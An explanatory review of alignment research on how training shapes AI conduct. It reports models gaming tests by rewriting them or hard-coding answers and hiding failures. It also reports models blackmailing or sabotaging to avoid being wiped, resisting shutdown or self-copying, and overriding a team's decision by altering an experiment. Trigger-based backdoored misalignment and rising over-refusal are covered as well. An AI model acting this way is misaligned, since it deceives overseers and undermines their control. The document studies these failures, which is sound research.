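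In the arithmetic game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test. On HumanEval, it hard-coded the answers, so it can't merely have repeated a memorised trick. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general disposition to exploit the score. The models may instead have hard-coded the answers because training on the game made them worse at ordinary coding and they could no longer solve the problems.

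Training on the arithmetic game probably doesn't by itself explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated more on coding problems. As the researchers increased the penalty for cheating in the game, the model's cheating fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a harder set of coding problems, even though the penalized models had also trained on the game. However, the 15% on HumanEval is still about five times the rate before any training.

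Their penalty also shows a limitation of the threshold. A genuine solution earned 1, a failed attempt earned 0 and a successful cheat earned 1 minus the penalty, so in principle any penalty makes honest work the better strategy. But a model that can't solve a particular puzzle earns 0 for an honest attempt, while a successful cheat still earns 0.25 under the largest penalty, 0.75. The developer in the running example would have the same problem if a report that admitted a failed project earned nothing.

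In the arithmetic game, the models could learn to solve many of the puzzles, and all the penalties brought cheating below 20%. When the researchers instead removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout RL, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. They could remove these examples because they could verify every answer. A developer who can't tell an honest research report from a misleading one can't filter reports this way.

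### From bad code to bad advice

Training a model on a narrow task can affect its behaviour on unrelated tasks. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every response contained code with an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as a request for ideas from someone who was bored. Some answers encouraged dangerous behaviour, and others claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

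The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They compared it with three other kinds of fine-tuning:

- The same kind of training on secure code. This shows whether fine-tuning on code is enough to cause the effect.
- Training the model to comply with harmful requests. This shows whether the effect is just a loss of the tendency to refuse.
- Training on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly ask for it, for instance to teach a class about security. This keeps the code and changes the reason for writing it.

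None of the three comparisons produced similar misalignment. In the last one, the model learned to write the same flawed code without becoming generally harmful. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intent the training examples imply. Hiding a flaw in code implies an assistant that harms its users, but providing the same code on request does not.

Training a model on insecure code also makes it give harmful advice, which is perhaps not too surprising because insecure code can harm whoever runs it. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used less harmful training data. They fine-tuned four models on over a thousand examples of reward hacking in short, low-stakes tasks, such as writing poetry and coding simple functions. The models went on to exploit scoring methods in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also fantasised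 about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down. Taylor and colleagues call their evidence preliminary because their tasks were simple and the models imitated the hacks instead of discovering them through RL.

Realistic training can produce a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes how Anthropic's models found ways to hack coding tasks during RL and then behaved badly on unrelated tasks. The coding tasks came from Anthropic's actual training process. According to Khalifa and colleagues, the bad behaviour included cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code meant for safety research.

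Shen's milder results are not directly comparable with those of Betley and colleagues because the experiments measured different things. Shen tested whether models broke rules in other workflows and did not ask them about dictatorship or dangerous advice, so broader misalignment could have gone unnoticed. Betley and colleagues chose questions likely to reveal the problem, so their results do not imply that a fifth of all the model's answers became harmful.

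### When the setting decides the direction

The same kind of flawed reward can affect the same models very differently across settings. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three simulated environments. The training was on-policy, meaning each model learned only from its own responses. The reward was another model's estimate of how satisfied the user would be. Half of the simulated users welcomed bad advice or flattery, and the other half did not. The researchers measured how much more harmfully a model treated the susceptible half than the other half.

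In an environment called Therapy Talk, the model acts as a therapist, and its instructions identify which users are easily influenced. In Action Advice, it is a general chatbot for people considering something harmful, and it has to infer from users' writing styles which ones want approval. In a third environment, it discusses politics and can please users by agreeing with them.

Larger models exploited susceptible users less in Therapy Talk, where the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84. In Action Advice and the political environment, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. A developer who tested only Therapy Talk might reasonably have chosen the largest model for all three environments, which would have been the wrong choice for the other two.

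To explain the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist was alone enough to remove the link between size and greater exploitation. The results approached those of Therapy Talk only after the researchers also stated which users were vulnerable and gave both groups the same writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at spotting subtle opportunities to exploit users.

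In Therapy Talk, two models with 7 billion parameters that had only been pretrained exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, so size does not explain why the larger chat models exploited users less. Eshuijs and colleagues credit safety training, which makes harmful responses rare, so that on-policy RL has few of them to reinforce. This is plausible, although chat models differ from pretrained ones in more than safety training. Eshuijs and colleagues also argue that training on responses from other sources would bypass this protection, but their main experiments did not include such a run.

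Tests before RL did little to predict the outcome. Three Qwen models initially treated the two groups alike, but one ended up exploiting susceptible users far more than the other two in Therapy Talk. A sycophancy benchmark predicted exploitation well in Action Advice, where safer scores correlated with less exploitation (−0.87). In Therapy Talk, the correlation was +0.31 and not statistically significant.

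Each model was trained and tested in the same environment, so this study does not measure transfer. It still matters for generalising from the other experiments, which mostly vary the training data or the reward, because a result about shortcuts in one environment may depend on details such as the model's assigned role or the clues it has about its users.

### What the models may have learned

One explanation for the spread is that models learn to seek reward in general. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it forms a picture of its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model would look for whatever exploit a new task offers. This explanation fits the switch from rewriting tests to writing in answers in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, and the preference for less knowledgeable graders that Taylor and colleagues found.

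But some of the misconduct earned no reward, as when a model in Shen's study replaced truthful test results by hand. In the changing-evidence workflows, the model trained on task reward alone committed violations in 30 of 64 attempts, but only 6 of those 30 earned more than the best compliant attempt could. Carelessness about rules explains the other 24 at least as well as a search for reward does. Emergent misalignment is even harder to explain as a search for reward, because the models that learned to write insecure code had only imitated examples and received no reward.

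Another explanation is that training changes the character a model adopts. Pretraining text contains many kinds of people, and examples of secretly flawed code may lead the model to continue as the kind of person who would write it, who might also give cruel advice. This would explain why insecure code had no such effect when users had asked for it. Khalifa and colleagues also found that the model hardly cheated in testing if they had told it to exploit the loophole during training and then left out that instruction. This fits the explanation, since following an instruction to cheat may be weak evidence of a model's character. But the model may also have learned to cheat only when told to, which would produce the same result.

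A change of character is a less natural explanation for Shen's results. The model trained only on task reward followed most rules in some workflows and few in others, which suggests that it had several separate habits. However, the experiment did not directly test the model's character.

Surface similarity explains some of this variation. On this view, a bad habit appears wherever a new task looks enough like the training tasks, much as safe behaviour can depend on a familiar format. Betley and colleagues found direct evidence of this when their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers if required to write them as Python code. The Python format even produced misalignment in models that had shown none with the original questions. They also trained GPT-4o on sequences of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and found that misalignment was strongest when the test questions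 had the same structure as the training prompts.

Similarity between tasks can't fully explain the spread, since questions about boredom or marriage look nothing like coding tasks. It may determine when a model shows a trait it has learned for some other reason. If so, a model could seem well behaved in ordinary conversation but misbehave in tasks that resemble its training. Betley and colleagues produced models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word.

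The developer in the running example could test these explanations on a copy of the model that had learned to fake success in coding. Before each research report, the developer would tell the model either that the grader rewards honesty or that it rewards impressive results. If the model hides failures only when told that the grader rewards impressive results, it is probably seeking reward. If it hides them either way and also gives worse advice in ungraded conversations, a change of character is more likely. If it hides them mainly in reports laid out like coding summaries, the habit depends on the format.

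The answer would also affect how much the developer could trust later tests. A model that is careless or unkind in general will probably show it in a large enough test. A reward-seeking model could pass every test where it expects honesty to be graded and still hide failures in reports it expects nobody to check.

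## Teaching principles and varying the training data

Developers can't write a safety exercise for every task a model will meet, so they need safety training that also works on tasks outside the training data. They can teach the model the reasons for good conduct, hoping it will apply them elsewhere. They can also vary the training tasks so widely that few new tasks are completely unlike them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried both after its Claude models did badly on one of the company's own tests.

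### The blackmail test

The test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a set of simulations with fictional people. In one scenario, the model is an agent whose assigned goal is to serve American interests. It reads a company's email and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. It can accept the decision or threaten to expose him. Kutasov and colleagues mostly report how often a model takes the harmful option, averaged over three scenarios in which it can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average was 22%. On blackmail alone, Claude Opus 4's rate was as high as 96%, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work.

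Anthropic considered three explanations: its safety training might have accidentally rewarded the wrong behaviour, its training for skills might have had a harmful side effect, or its safety training might have had a gap that left the model to act as its pretraining text suggested an AI would. Anthropic now thinks the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was chat without tools, which had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat. When a prompt left the model to manage a mailbox on its own and threatened its existence, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of the kind of dramatic story in which AIs often behave badly.

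An experiment supports this. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. Some of its good conduct therefore depended on playing the character that safety training had given it.

The evidence against the second explanation is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that conduct improved during RL, whereas a harmful reward should have made it worse. But their RL runs used environments meant to teach harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about the side effects of RL on coding or research tasks. Anthropic's experiments with reward hacking had already shown that such side effects can occur.

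### Examples with and without reasons

Anthropic first tried training on dilemmas very similar to those in the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant resisted the unethical option, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. This lowered the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%.

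The researchers then changed how the model wrote the example responses by adding an instruction to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The most effective version described an AI that admits its uncertainty, opposes deception, and argues openly against unjust rules but leaves the final decision to humans. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the responses.

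The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of examples, but in the second it gave more attention to its ethical obligations. In one example, it said that altering performance data would be falsification and that it should object to an unfair measure through proper channels. Training on the second set reduced misconduct to about 3%. Extended thinking was off, so the assistant gave its reasons in the visible response rather than in a private chain of thought.

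| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| No additional data | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, 30M tokens | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas with reasons, about 30M tokens | about 3% |
| Test-like dilemmas with reasons, 85M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |

Repeating some of these comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the advantage of adding reasons.

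### Advice to a user with a dilemma

In the most efficient dataset in the table, the assistant advises a user who has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight. The AI itself faces no temptation. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act on more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the approval process. The assistant declines to name a new threshold for acting without approval. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting software take small, reversible measures immediately while people approve the larger ones.

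To produce this data, Anthropic had Claude write scenarios based on sections of its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave, and then revise the prompts. Claude next drafted a response to each prompt and rewrote it with the relevant section in view. Skipping the prompt revision made little difference (2%, within the margin of error). Skipping the final rewrite raised the misconduct rate to 19%, so most of the benefit depended on the quality of the responses.

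Training on about 3 million tokens of advice achieved the same result as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those dilemmas. A good score on a test is also weaker evidence about other tasks when the model was trained on that test's scenarios.

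However, the advice data was closer to the test than its format suggests. To generate the data, Anthropic gave Claude a summary of the behaviour it was worried about, an AI taking extreme action to advance its interests, and asked for relevant principles. The result shows that what a model learns from giving advice can carry over to its own actions, but Anthropic already knew what it needed to teach. Similarly, a developer worried that a model will leave failures out of its research reports could train it to advise scientists who are tempted to leave failed experiments out of a paper. It is not known whether the model would then disclose its own failures.

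### How much of the effect comes from the reasons

The final rewriting could have improved the advice in several ways, so Anthropic's comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this effect on a much simpler behaviour in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with the final answer in a box. The model then boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas, 10.3% of the time. The rate rose to 94.5% when every training response began by stating that the model always boxes its final answer.

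But a neutral opening sentence, which said only that the question was one of a larger set, raised the rate to 62.5%. Other filler sentences had smaller effects, with rates as low as 21.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. The successful sentence also states a rule without giving a reason for it, so the experiment mainly shows that stating a general policy helps a model apply it widely.

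Their two richer experiments used real reasons. In one, Qwen3.5-4B learned to consider animal welfare when giving advice. It expressed more concern for animals on new prompts when the training responses explained that concern than when they gave the same recommendations for ordinary practical reasons. This is partly expected, because the grader scored how much concern the answers expressed, and only the training responses that explained the concern contained much of it.

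The other experiment taught the model to argue against being shut down, and again the most explicit reasons had the strongest effect in new scenarios. Giving reasons can therefore make bad behaviour, as well as good, carry over to new scenarios.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found little benefit from giving a model reasons for its rules. It compared three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public parameters. All three had the same five rules, including rules to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The first gave no reasons, the second said that the model must follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of the rules from the fifth, loyalty to America. For example, the third told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. After training with documents,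 example answers and RL, the three versions did not differ much in honesty or misalignment, and none was consistently better.

This is reasonable evidence against the idea that any justification helps, but weaker evidence against Anthropic's method, because a strained patriotic argument for avoiding harm is a poor substitute for thoughtful ethical advice. All three versions were also trained on answers written with an instruction to consider the constitution, so even the model with bare rules had been trained on reasoning about them. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model per constitution, which could hide small differences.

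### Documents and stories about good conduct

Anthropic also tried to change the expectations about AI that Claude had learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents, which are texts written by a language model to resemble ordinary pretraining data. Some were blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts that discussed Claude's constitution. Others were stories about AIs that behave well, but the stories did not focus on blackmail or the other temptations in the test.

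A large collection of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than the 22% above because it covers only blackmail, in a different model that had received only a small amount of generic chat training. In another experiment, a dataset of over 300 million tokens reduced the rate from more than 60% to 25%, and larger datasets continued to help up to about 350 million tokens.

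Models learned the constitution better from documents than from question-and-answer chats with the same content, at least on tests of factual recall. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to acquiring facts from documents, whereas chat may teach the model that its character makes things up when asked about the topic. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had probably not just memorised it. But they still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5.

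The stories were meant to show the reasoning behind good decisions. In about 12,000 of them, the narration described how an AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

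### Whether the improvement lasts

Safety training is of little use if later training erases it. To test whether this happens, Anthropic ran RL on four versions of a small Claude model that had received different amounts of document and safety training. The versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead throughout. This is encouraging, but the RL was meant to make the models harmless, so it had the same aim as the earlier training. Developers also need to know what happens when later training is unrelated to safety or works against it.

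Evidence about indifferent training comes from Model Spec Midtraining, a method from Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026). A model spec, such as Claude's constitution, describes how a model should behave. The method first trains a model on synthetic documents about its spec, then fine-tunes it on responses that follow the spec. Anthropic says the first stage is meant to shape how the model generalises from the second. Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared a spec containing only rules with one that explained the values behind the same rules. The explanations made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify breaking it, as Khursheed and colleagues note, but the models were tested without further RL.

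De la Fuente and Conmy tested how well the method's effects last. They took two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li, Wichers and colleagues had fine-tuned to follow a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less attached to its own survival. Only one had first trained on the documents. The conduct measure was the average rate at which the model commits murder or copies itself elsewhere in simulated scenarios. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions on harmless, unrelated examples and calculated how much of the improvement disappeared:

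$$\text{share lost} = \frac{r_{\text{later}} - r_{\text{trained}}}{r_{\text{original}} - r_{\text{trained}}}$$

Here $r$ is the misconduct rate, measured for the original model, the safety-trained model, and the safety-trained model after later training. If safety training lowers the rate from 50% to 10% and later training raises it to 30%, half of the improvement is lost. At their worst points, the version without document training had lost 88% of the improvement and the version with it had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its exact size.

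Fine-tuning on responses written by Claude lowered Qwen's score on GPQA, the science benchmark. Including ordinary answers written by Qwen itself in the training data from the start recovered most of the loss and preserved the good conduct. Adding them after the safety training also restored the science score, but it eroded the conduct.

Khursheed and colleagues studied the hardest case, in which later RL rewards breaking the rules. They first rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. For gpt-oss-20b without the constitutional training, the rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with that training reached 60% at step 60, and by step 120 their rate was about the same as gpt-oss-20b's.

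In 92% of the harmful answers, the models first reasoned that their rules did not apply, for instance on the grounds that a homemade blade is only a small weapon, so they had not simply forgotten the rules. The figure for gpt-oss-20b was 34%.

In a second experiment, the researchers used RL on coding tasks that the model could cheat on. The constitutional training did not stop it from learning to cheat. It still learned to cheat when the researchers devoted about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric. The model was rewarded for endorsing this rule in conversation, but that did not carry over to coding, where it was rewarded for cheating.

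Elsewhere, on short written tasks with an exploitable score, the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same RL. Constitution training might therefore protect behaviour on tasks not included in later training, even if it fails on the tasks with the faulty reward.

These results fit the caution of Kutasov and colleagues, who don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it, and who still regard good rewards as necessary. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also supports this caution. It trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to stop the model from becoming misaligned in other ways when it learned to hack, but they did not.

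### OpenAI's test of similar documents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result for synthetic documents. The experiment used data from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% synthetic documents. In these documents, AIs choose well in high-stakes situations. The models then answered multiple-choice questions by choosing between a good and a bad action. The documents reduced bad choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions without matching documents. Random guessing would give 50%, so the models trained without these documents were not far from chance.

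OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AIs, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the versions ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. This pattern mostly disappeared on other tests. On five of seven chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad examples scored about the same. Training on good examples led to better conduct on a blackmail test, while training on bad examples led to better conduct on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. On agent tests, which covered secret rule-breaking and impossible coding problems, the three versions' average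 scores did not differ significantly.

Surprisingly, on every chat test, training on either set of documents gave scores at least as high as training on neither. OpenAI suggests that documents about AI safety may make the subject more salient to a model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that after ordinary safety training, their model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the one with no added documents. OpenAI did not train a version on unrelated documents, so part of the improvement in its tests may come from the extra training itself.

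The studies differ in several ways:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of Claude's constitution, and stories about admirable AIs | Fictional scenarios in which an AI makes a good or bad choice |
| Amount | Up to about 350M tokens | About 340M tokens per version |
| Model | Small and mid-sized Claude models | A model the size of o4-mini |
| Later training | Generic chat, then RL for harmlessness in the persistence test | RL for reasoning skills, no safety training |
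| Tests | Blackmail and similar dilemmas, constitution questions, an automated assessment | Multiple choice, seven chat tests, secret rule-breaking, impossible coding tasks |

A likely reason for the different results is that Anthropic's documents described in detail the character that the model would later adopt, while OpenAI's described AIs in general. In later training, Anthropic's RL rewarded the kind of conduct that the documents described, but OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference, because the largest datasets were about equal in size. The inclusion of reasons probably doesn't either, since OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

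The results conflict less than they seem to. Blackmail is the only kind of test that both studies ran, and documents about good conduct helped in both. OpenAI's impossible coding tasks measure reward hacking, which Kutasov and colleagues never claimed to reduce. The studies leave in dispute whether general stories about good AIs still improve an agent's conduct after RL for skills. OpenAI's evidence suggests that they may not, and Anthropic did not report an equivalent run. The most direct test would be to use Anthropic's documents in OpenAI's training.

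### Varying the decisions and the contexts

Anthropic also found some benefit in changing the setting of its safety tasks. It took RL tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in chat and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts, leaving the user's message unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task. A model trained on a mixture that included these versions improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests than one trained on plain chat alone.

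Kutasov and colleagues describe the reduction as substantial in their introduction and as "small but significant" where they report the result. They also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the reduction can't be attributed to the tools alone. The finding still fits the earlier evidence that refusal in chat carries over poorly to tool use. If the presence of tools had been a sign that safety training did not apply, including tools in the training data could weaken that association even if they went unused.

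*Broadening the training set for alignment* argues more generally for such variety. It compares learning good conduct to learning what a fork is. An object-recognition network trained only on forks with three to five tines may fail on one with two, and more photographs of three-tined forks in different lighting won't help. The training examples need to vary the number of tines as well as the lighting.

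In safety training, varying the number of tines corresponds to varying the decision. The essay suggests scenarios in which a user argues that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control, or the model realises it could influence people to run the world better. Varying the lighting corresponds to changing each scenario's details, length and setting while keeping the right decision the same. Anthropic's unused tools vary the context, and its advice data also varies the decision. OpenAI also used RL to reward broad beneficial traits, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026).

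In the running example, varying only the context would mean asking the model to disclose failed tests across many programming languages and log formats. Varying the decision would mean including cases where it has to admit that it skipped a control, chose the best of ten runs or found evidence against its own conclusion. A model that has learned only to disclose failed tests might still leave these facts out of a research report.

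Recent tests suggest that Claude's behaviour depends on the kind of decision it faces. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original blackmail test. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a separate set of tests for similar misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a misconduct rate near zero, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 33.1% and Grok 4.20 averaged 36.3%. But in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested the same Sonnet model as a research agent whose team had overruled its ethical objection to an experiment. It blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 11 of 20 runs, though it always told the team. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so this rate does not represent ordinary use.

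The essay offers no experiments, and its author is unsure how much broader training would help. One worry is about training a model to reach particular conclusions about its own goals. If the rest of its training has rewarded something else, a model that reasons well might notice the conflict and decide that the stated goals were never its real ones. Khursheed and colleagues saw a milder effect when RL rewarded their models for breaking their rules. The models still cited the rule against causing harm, but found reasons why it did not cover the request.

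## Rewarding good conduct in a small share of the training mix

A developer can reward good conduct directly in a small part of RL, instead of explaining it to the model, and leave the rest of the training unchanged. OpenAI tried this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* to find out whether good conduct can spread from a narrow set of tasks as widely as misconduct does after training on insecure code.

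### The scenarios and their rubrics

The researchers chose fifteen traits to reward. One is truthfulness, which means making the strongest claim the evidence supports. Another is corrigibility, which means accepting redirection or shutdown and preserving human oversight. A third, "constraint-honest pragmatism", means pursuing the real goal without quietly breaking the task's rules, rather than taking a shortcut.

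A language model wrote each training conversation from a description of one trait and one of twelve domains, such as health, law, engineering or scientific research. The researchers steered it towards realistic cases with competing values, pressure from the user or uncertain facts, where neither ordinary helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would be good enough. Each conversation came with a rubric listing what a good response should do and avoid.

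In one conversation, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial the model cited earlier. The rubric requires the model to retract the claim clearly, invent no sources, separate evidence on Crohn's from evidence on ulcerative colitis, and offer only claims the user can check.

These conversations made up 5% of the RL mix, and the rest was OpenAI's standard RL data. The control run started from the same model and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the standard data. Another run used the same conversations as the trait run but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. On ten representative evaluations, this helpfulness run did not differ significantly from the control, while the trait run did significantly better on seven. The benefit therefore came from what OpenAI rewarded rather than from the conversations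 alone.

The first-order formula suggests when such a small share might be enough. Suppose that an average trait example lowers the loss for some kind of conduct by $a$, and an average standard example raises it by $h$. The conduct improves during training if

$$0.05\,a > 0.95\,h, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad a > 19\,h$$

A 5% share is plenty if the standard data barely affects the conduct, since $h$ is then close to zero, but it may be too little if the standard data often rewards shortcuts. Even then, the trait model would do better than the control, whose loss rises by the full $h$ per example. Beating the control therefore shows that the trait data helped, but not that conduct improved during RL.

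### Results on 53 other evaluations

On new conversations testing seven of the fifteen traits, the control averaged 0.406 and the trait model 0.607. Truthfulness rose from 0.371 to 0.542 and corrigibility from 0.264 to 0.468. Training had covered all seven traits, so these scores measure only transfer to new conversations of a familiar kind.

The researchers also ran 53 public and internal evaluations that were independent of the training data, covering areas including deception, reward hacking, harmful agent tasks and health advice. The trait model beat the control on 44 of them, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for multiple comparisons, the trait model did significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on 3, with no clear difference on the other 20. The paper does not name the 3 evaluations with significantly worse results,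 and a developer would want to know which they were before copying the method.

A lot of misconduct also remained. In a test of deceptive tool use, the misconduct rate was 91.3% for the control and 67.8% for the trait model. This is still encouraging because OpenAI had not explicitly trained for good conduct with tools, and refusals learned in chat often fail to carry over to tool use. In a test of scheming, the rate fell from 68.0% to 39.4%. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, the rates were almost the same (49.7% and 47.3%), although a different measurement on such tasks elsewhere in the paper shows a clear improvement.

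The trait model also did better on skill benchmarks. It scored 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 23.4% for the control. This is odd because conversations about honesty and fairness are unlikely to teach software engineering. The trait run may have turned out well by chance, since the paper's error bars cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the improvements in conduct, because two further runs with trait rewards also beat the control and the helpfulness run did not.

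No outside group appears to have replicated these experiments. Replication would be hard because OpenAI's standard RL mix and some of the evaluations are internal.

### One domain left out, and one domain alone

To test transfer between domains, the researchers removed all health and science conversations from the trait data and trained another model. This model still beat the control on evaluations of health and mental-health advice, including some with rubrics written by physicians. Its gains were similar to those of the model trained on all twelve domains.

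This closely resembles the problem of an unevaluated task. OpenAI left health out of the trait rewards, but not necessarily out of the other 95% of the training, just as a developer might train a model on research reports without rewarding honest disclosure in them. However, the physicians' rubrics reward medical accuracy as well as good conduct, so the gains may partly reflect more accurate answers rather than better conduct.

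In the opposite experiment, the 5% consisted only of health conversations with rewards for good conduct. OpenAI had earlier found that fine-tuning a model on wrong answers in one narrow field made it misaligned more widely, and the new run tested whether good conduct spreads in the same way. The health-only model beat the control on 17 of 19 evaluations. Fourteen of the improvements were significant, one evaluation got significantly worse, and the average improvement was 11.3 points. These are its results on four evaluations unrelated to health, where higher scores are better:

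| Evaluation | Control | Health-only | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | Yes |
| Not deceiving in the chain of thought | 0.595 | 0.663 | Yes |
| Questions about the model's values and aims | 0.940 | 0.983 | Yes |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | No |

The coding result is the most impressive because medical conversations are very different from programming. By contrast, constitutional training did not stop Khursheed and colleagues' model from learning to cheat at coding, but their RL rewarded cheating. How often OpenAI's standard data rewards cheating is unknown, so $h$ may have been much smaller in OpenAI's experiment.

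In its blog post on *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, OpenAI adds that its models trained on a lot of health data do especially well on held-out alignment tests, but it gives no figures.

Both experiments changed the domain but kept the general kind of conduct the same. A model rewarded for truthfulness about medicine became more honest elsewhere, but no run left truthfulness out of the reward and then tested honesty. The researchers suggest that a test of cheating at coding and a rubric for truthful medical advice may depend on the same underlying honesty. If so, a developer would still need to know which traits matter on the unevaluated task.

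### Refusals and familiar tests

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. Across the alignment evaluations, the control refused 13.2% of the time and the trait model 23.9%. In everyday chat, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, so a user would meet nearly twice as many. The researchers therefore also compared scores only on questions that neither model refused:

| Evaluation | Refusals, control | Refusals, trait model | Score change without refusals |
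|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in the chain of thought | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |
| Impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +0.078 |

With refusals excluded, the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110. But the average gain was larger on the seven evaluations that tested traits from the training data (0.199) than on the other thirteen (0.061). Excluding refusals nearly eliminated the gains on scheming and chain-of-thought deception, so more frequent refusal probably explains much of the improvement on those two tests.

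Refusing a deceptive task may well be the right response, and excluding refusals removes that benefit from the comparison. But in the running example, the model has to write the research report and disclose the failed experiments in it, so the gains that remain without refusals are a better guide to what trait training might do for disclosure.

One of the paper's examples is close to this case. A student has lost the measurements from an enzyme experiment and asks for something honest to hand in within 45 minutes. The control offers typical values, labelled as illustrative. The trait model tells the student not to invent numbers and suggests handing in the methods, the expected trend and a statement that the data is missing. This is good advice, but missing data is much easier to recognise when the user has just mentioned it than when the model has to find it among hundreds of experiment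 files.

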